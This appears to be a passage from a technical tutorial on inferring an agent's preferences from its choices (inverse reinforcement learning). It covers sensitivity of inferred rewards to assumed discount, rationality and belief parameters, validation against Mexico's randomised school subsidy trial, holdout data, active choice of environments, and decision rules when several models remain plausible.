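L = (1 − ln 4/β) / (γ³q)

where q is the agent's estimate of the chance that the late prize will arrive. Take β = 5, γ = 0.9 and q = 1 as the baseline, which gives L = 0.99. Suppose that a helper can give the agent either the late prize or an alternative worth 1.2, immediately and with certainty. On the baseline inference, the helper should give the alternative.

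The table shows the effect of lowering each assumed value by 10%. Regret is what the agent loses if the lower value is correct but the helper still acts on the baseline.

| Assumption changed | Inferred L | Change in L | Early choices with the late prize one step away | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | – | 63% | 0 |
| β = 4.5 | 0.95 | −4% | 66% | 0 |
| γ = 0.81 | 1.36 | +37% | 38% | 0.16 |
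| q = 0.9 | 1.10 | +11% | 63% | 0 |

Only the change in γ makes the late prize worth more than 1.2, so only γ reverses the decision. It has the largest effect because the formula applies it three times. Of the other two assumptions, q has more effect on the inferred value, but only β affects the prediction for the nearer prize.

Changing two assumptions together can reveal effects that aren't in the table. Lowering γ and q raises L to 1.51, but lowering γ and β raises it only to 1.30 because their effects partly cancel. If the alternative were worth 1.32, lowering γ alone would reverse the decision, but lowering β as well would restore the original decision.

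This ranking of assumptions holds only near the baseline. With a baseline β of 1.5, lowering β by 10% would change L from 0.10 to −0.04, a larger proportional change than γ causes. If the late prize were only one step away, γ and q would matter equally.

The ranking also depends on the decision. If the alternative were worth 0.97, the late prize would be the better choice under the baseline, and only the change in β would reverse that.

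Changing every assumption by the same percentage is convenient for a first look, but the observer may be more certain of some assumptions than others. They might know γ to within 0.02 and have almost no idea what the agent believes about the late prize. It therefore helps to calculate how far each assumption would have to move to reverse the decision. With the alternative at 1.2, the late prize becomes the better choice if γ is below 0.845, q is below 0.83, or β is above 11. The observer can then judge which of these is most plausible.

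### Testing every model on every type of agent

The table above shows one agent's behaviour under different interpretations. A crossed design varies the agent as well as the interpretation. The observer simulates several types of agent whose preferences are known, then infers each agent's preferences with each model. Milli and Dragan's comparison of literal people and teachers was a small example, with two types of person and two models.

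In the next table, all four agents value the late prize at 1. Each row is a type of agent, each column is a model the observer assumes, and each entry is the inferred value of L.

| Agent | Assumes baseline | Assumes β = 4.5 | Assumes γ = 0.81 | Assumes q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.37 | 1.11 |
| β = 4.5 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| γ = 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
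| q = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.00 |

On the diagonal, where the observer assumes the correct model, every answer is right. In a realistic simulation, some would be wrong because the observer would have limited data and might be unable to identify the rewards. Chan and colleagues also found that some agents are easier to learn from than others. Comparing each entry with the diagonal entry in the same row isolates the loss of accuracy caused by a wrong assumption.

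Each column shows how one model performs when the observer is unsure what type of agent they are watching. When the alternative is worth 1.2, the helper should give it to all four agents. Only the model with γ = 0.81 leads to mistakes. It overestimates the late prize for the three more patient agents, so each of them loses 0.2.

γ = 0.9 is not always the safer assumption. If the agents valued the late prize at 1.5, an observer who assumed the baseline would infer a value of 1.09 for the impatient agent and wrongly give it the alternative, a loss of 0.3. The observer should therefore repeat the simulation with several sets of true preferences. Even then, the table covers only the types of agent the observer thought to include.

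### Data that can distinguish the models

All the models in the first table fit the observed choices perfectly, so more observations of the same choice would not help tell them apart. The problem is general because the estimate R = ln π fits any policy of a maximum causal entropy agent. A poor fit can count against a model whose reward function has a restricted form, but when several models fit well, their fit does not show which is right.

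Changing the environment can help distinguish between two possible values of the agent's discount factor, γ. With the late prize one step away, the agent takes the early one 63% of the time if γ is 0.9 and 38% if γ is 0.81. The theorem about value-distinguishing environments relies on comparisons like this, although it assumes the observer already knows the discount factors.

The observer can also measure beliefs separately, for example by asking the agent how likely the late prize is to arrive or by offering bets on it. If the agent answers 90%, the observer can set q to 0.9 instead of guessing. As another check, the observer can guarantee that the late prize will arrive. An agent that had put the chance at 90% would then take the early prize 73% of the time instead of 80%.

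Incentives help to measure β when the observer knows how much the agent values them. Suppose the agent values a bonus at 0.2, and the observer adds it to the early prize. The share of early choices rises from 80% to 92% if β is 5, but only to 83% if β is 1. It is easier to know how much the agent values an incentive when the incentive is money than when it is most other things.

A more demanding test is to withhold the results of an intervention, fit the model without them, and see whether it predicts them.

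### A model tested against a randomised trial

In 1997 the Mexican government began paying poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. To evaluate the scheme, it randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to serve as a comparison. The payments averaged about a quarter of a family's income.

Todd and Wolpin (2003), in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*, fitted a model only to families who were not receiving a school subsidy in Mexico, then predicted how families in the other villages would respond to it. The published version is Wolpin and Todd (2006), *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*.

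In the model, parents look ahead when they decide whether to have another child and whether each child will study, work or stay at home. The data did not show how families responded to a change in the direct cost of school. The economists used children's wages instead, since a family gives up those wages when a child attends school. They had to assume that money from the subsidy affects a family the same way as money a child earns.

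Among children aged 12 to 15 in the subsidised villages, predicted and actual attendance were both roughly 75%, differing by 0.5 percentage points for girls and 0.8 for boys. The match may be partly luck, because the model had tended to underestimate attendance in this age group by a few points when there was no subsidy. It therefore probably overstated the effect of the subsidy.

The model predicted the subsidy's effect on attendance less accurately for boys than for girls. Todd and Wolpin predicted an increase of about 10 percentage points for girls, and the trial's estimates ranged from 7.9 to 10.3. They predicted a similar increase for boys, but the trial found smaller effects that were mostly not statistically significant. The model did worst on children who had finished sixth grade but were behind for their age. It overestimated their attendance by 7.2 points for girls and 8.4 for boys,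 although the trial measured the effect on these children imprecisely.

The study also checked an assumption about beliefs, that families in the comparison villages did not expect to receive the subsidy later. If they had expected it, they might have changed their behaviour in advance, and the model should then have fitted worse in 1998 than in 1997, before the scheme began. It fitted about equally well in both years.

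This is good evidence that the model can predict responses to a new subsidy, at least for girls, but weaker evidence about the families' other preferences. A subsidy adds a roughly fixed amount to the reward for attending school, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues showed that different reward functions that fit the same behaviour generally predict the same response to changes of that kind. The trial could therefore test how families value money and whether they plan as the model assumes, but it could not rule out every other reward function that fits.

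Withheld data can also come from ordinary changes in policy. Todd and Wolpin describe an earlier study of a firm that offered its older workers a bonus to retire. A model that assumed workers consider the future, fitted to data from before the offer, predicted their response better than a purely statistical model. In another study, of young men's careers, a model that assumed the men had no concern for the future produced implausible forecasts, which is evidence against that assumption.

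### What to withhold

The economists Galiani and Pantano recommend using some of the available variation to identify a model and reserving the rest to test it. What to reserve depends on the assumptions in question. In a review of studies that combine models with trials, Todd and Wolpin (2023) give the example of women who feel a stigma about claiming welfare. Nobody can observe this stigma in a comparison group that was never offered welfare, so a researcher who wants to include it has to fit the model to the group that was offered welfare and test it on the comparison group.

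Withholding data leaves less for estimating the model. *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*, by Schorfheide and Wolpin, argues that the practice is appealing but lacks a firm theoretical basis, and can be worse than using all the data. The main argument for withholding data is that researchers often revise a model until it fits, and if they have seen all the results, the final model can fit well but predict badly. In one numerical example that Todd and Wolpin describe, once this temptation was taken into account, the best choice was to withhold half the data and show the modellers only one of the trial's two groups.

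### Formal sensitivity analysis

Economists have developed ways to calculate sensitivity without refitting the model for every possible error. Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017), in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Parameter Estimates to Estimation Moments*, measure how quickly an estimate changes with each summary figure that it depends on. A reader who suspects that a figure is misleading can then calculate

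change in estimate ≈ sensitivity × error in the figure

In the corridor, the figure is p, the share of early choices. The sensitivity of L to p is

−1 / (βγ³p(1 − p)) = −1.71

Suppose a door sometimes jammed and forced the agent to take the early prize, so that p should have been 79% instead of 80%. L would then rise by about 0.017. This calculation takes almost no extra computation even for a complex model, but it is accurate only for small errors. If p should have been 90%, the formula gives a fall in L of 0.17, but the true fall is 0.22.

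Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, examine larger errors in a different assumption. Economists usually assume that the hidden bonuses and penalties behind people's choices follow a particular distribution, such as the Gumbel, because it makes the calculations easier. The assumption affects both the inferred preferences and any prediction made from them. Christensen and Connault search for the lowest and highest predictions that satisfy two conditions:

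D(F, F₀) ≤ δ, and the model still reproduces the observed choices

F₀ is the assumed distribution and F is any alternative. D measures how different they are, and δ is the largest difference the researcher allows. The search covers infinitely many distributions, but for a broad class of models it reduces to a problem with only a few unknowns. As δ grows, the range approaches what the researcher could conclude without assuming any particular distribution, provided F₀ does not exclude relevant possibilities.

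A simple check in the corridor is to replace the Gumbel-based noise with normal noise of the same spread. L falls only from 0.99 to 0.95, so the shape of the noise matters much less than γ. Christensen and Connault's method would search all nearby distributions instead of trying one. In their example with sequences of decisions, the possible error was larger in one direction than the other, which a local measure can miss.

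Neither method covers every assumption. An analysis of the noise keeps the rest of the model fixed, including the form of the goal. Todd and Wolpin also discuss a later proposal from Andrews and colleagues for making models more transparent. They report that the econometrician Bonhomme thought it helps readers understand the estimates but helps much less in judging whether predictions far outside the data are reliable. Bonhomme suggested using withheld data as well.

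### Choosing which environments to observe

When observations are expensive, the observer has to choose which environments to try. The method of Villin and colleagues starts by estimating how much each possible change in the rewards would affect the agent's behaviour in a given environment. It then calculates

gain(E) = max over v of I_E(v) / I_past(v)

In this formula, v is a possible change in the rewards, I_E(v) measures how strongly that change would affect behaviour in environment E, and I_past(v) is the total of this measure over all past observations. The observer picks the environment with the largest gain. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues used a related formula that accounts for all the uncertain changes, not only the one with the largest ratio.

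In one experiment, the method could choose among 100 mazes for the agent's demonstrations. The rewards it learned from 20 demonstrations worked as well as those learned from 100 demonstrations in mazes taken in turn. It often chose mazes in which the agent could not reach any goal. An agent in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that it values all the places it can reach equally.

How much the method helps depends on the environments available. In another experiment, the observer chose among ten environments, and the researchers tested the inferred rewards in 1,000 new ones. When some of the ten were much more distinctive than others, the worst loss was 0.13 when the observer actively chose environments and 0.20 when it used them in turn. When all ten were about equally different, the worst losses were 0.029 and 0.032, respectively. When all ten revealed the same information, the choice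 made no difference.

These results came from the version that chose actively from the beginning. The mathematical guarantee requires an initial phase of taking turns, and in the experiments a longer initial phase led to worse results.

When the behavioural model is slightly wrong, the guarantee includes an extra error that more demonstrations do not reduce. Choosing environments in this way is designed to reveal rewards under an assumed behavioural model, so it may miss environments that would expose a false assumption. To expose one, the observer should look for environments where the rival models make different predictions. In the corridor, moving the late prize closer is a good test of γ, since about 30 choices would usually be enough to tell 38% from 63%. Guaranteeing the prize is a weaker test of q, because telling 73% from 80% would take about 260 choices.

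### Acting when several models remain

These tests will usually leave some doubt, which the observer can deal with in three main ways. One is to average over the models, weighting each by its probability. If the helper weights the four models in the first table equally, the average value of the late prize is 1.10, so the helper should give the alternative, which is worth 1.2. If the helper includes every combination of the three changes, there are eight models and the average is 1.21, which slightly favours the late prize.

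Averaging always produces a decision, but the decision depends on which models the helper includes and how it weights them. When all the models fit the observed choices equally well, the helper cannot use those choices to correct the weights. Averaging also requires the models' rewards to be on a common scale. Here every model values the early prize at 1, but in general the scales may differ.

Reporting a set of preferences avoids choosing weights. Across the eight models, the late prize is worth between 0.95 and 1.51. It is therefore better than an alternative worth 0.9 and worse than one worth 1.6, but whether it is better than one worth 1.2 depends on the model. A set wide enough to be credible may be too wide to be useful, while a narrow set can give false confidence if it leaves out the true model.

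A helper who has to act can be cautious in more than one way. If it wants the best guaranteed outcome, it will give the alternative, because that guarantees the agent 1.2, while the late prize might be worth only 0.95. If it wants to limit regret, it will give the late prize, because that could lose only 0.25 compared with the better choice, while giving the alternative could lose 0.31. Either rule can give an unlikely model as much influence as a likely one, and so sacrifice value in the most probable cases.

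Skalse and Abate suggest using cautious methods and combining IRL with other data. In this example, the most useful data would come from letting the agent choose between the late prize and the alternative, with both available immediately. Since neither option is delayed or uncertain, γ and q don't affect the choice. With β = 5, the agent picks the alternative 74% of the time if the late prize is worth 0.99, and 31% of the time if it is worth 1.36. In both cases, the agent's mistakes lose it an average of about 0.05 per choice, much less than the helper could lose by guessing wrongly. This test isn't possible when the agent can't make the choice itself, as when a doctor has to decide for an unconscious patient.
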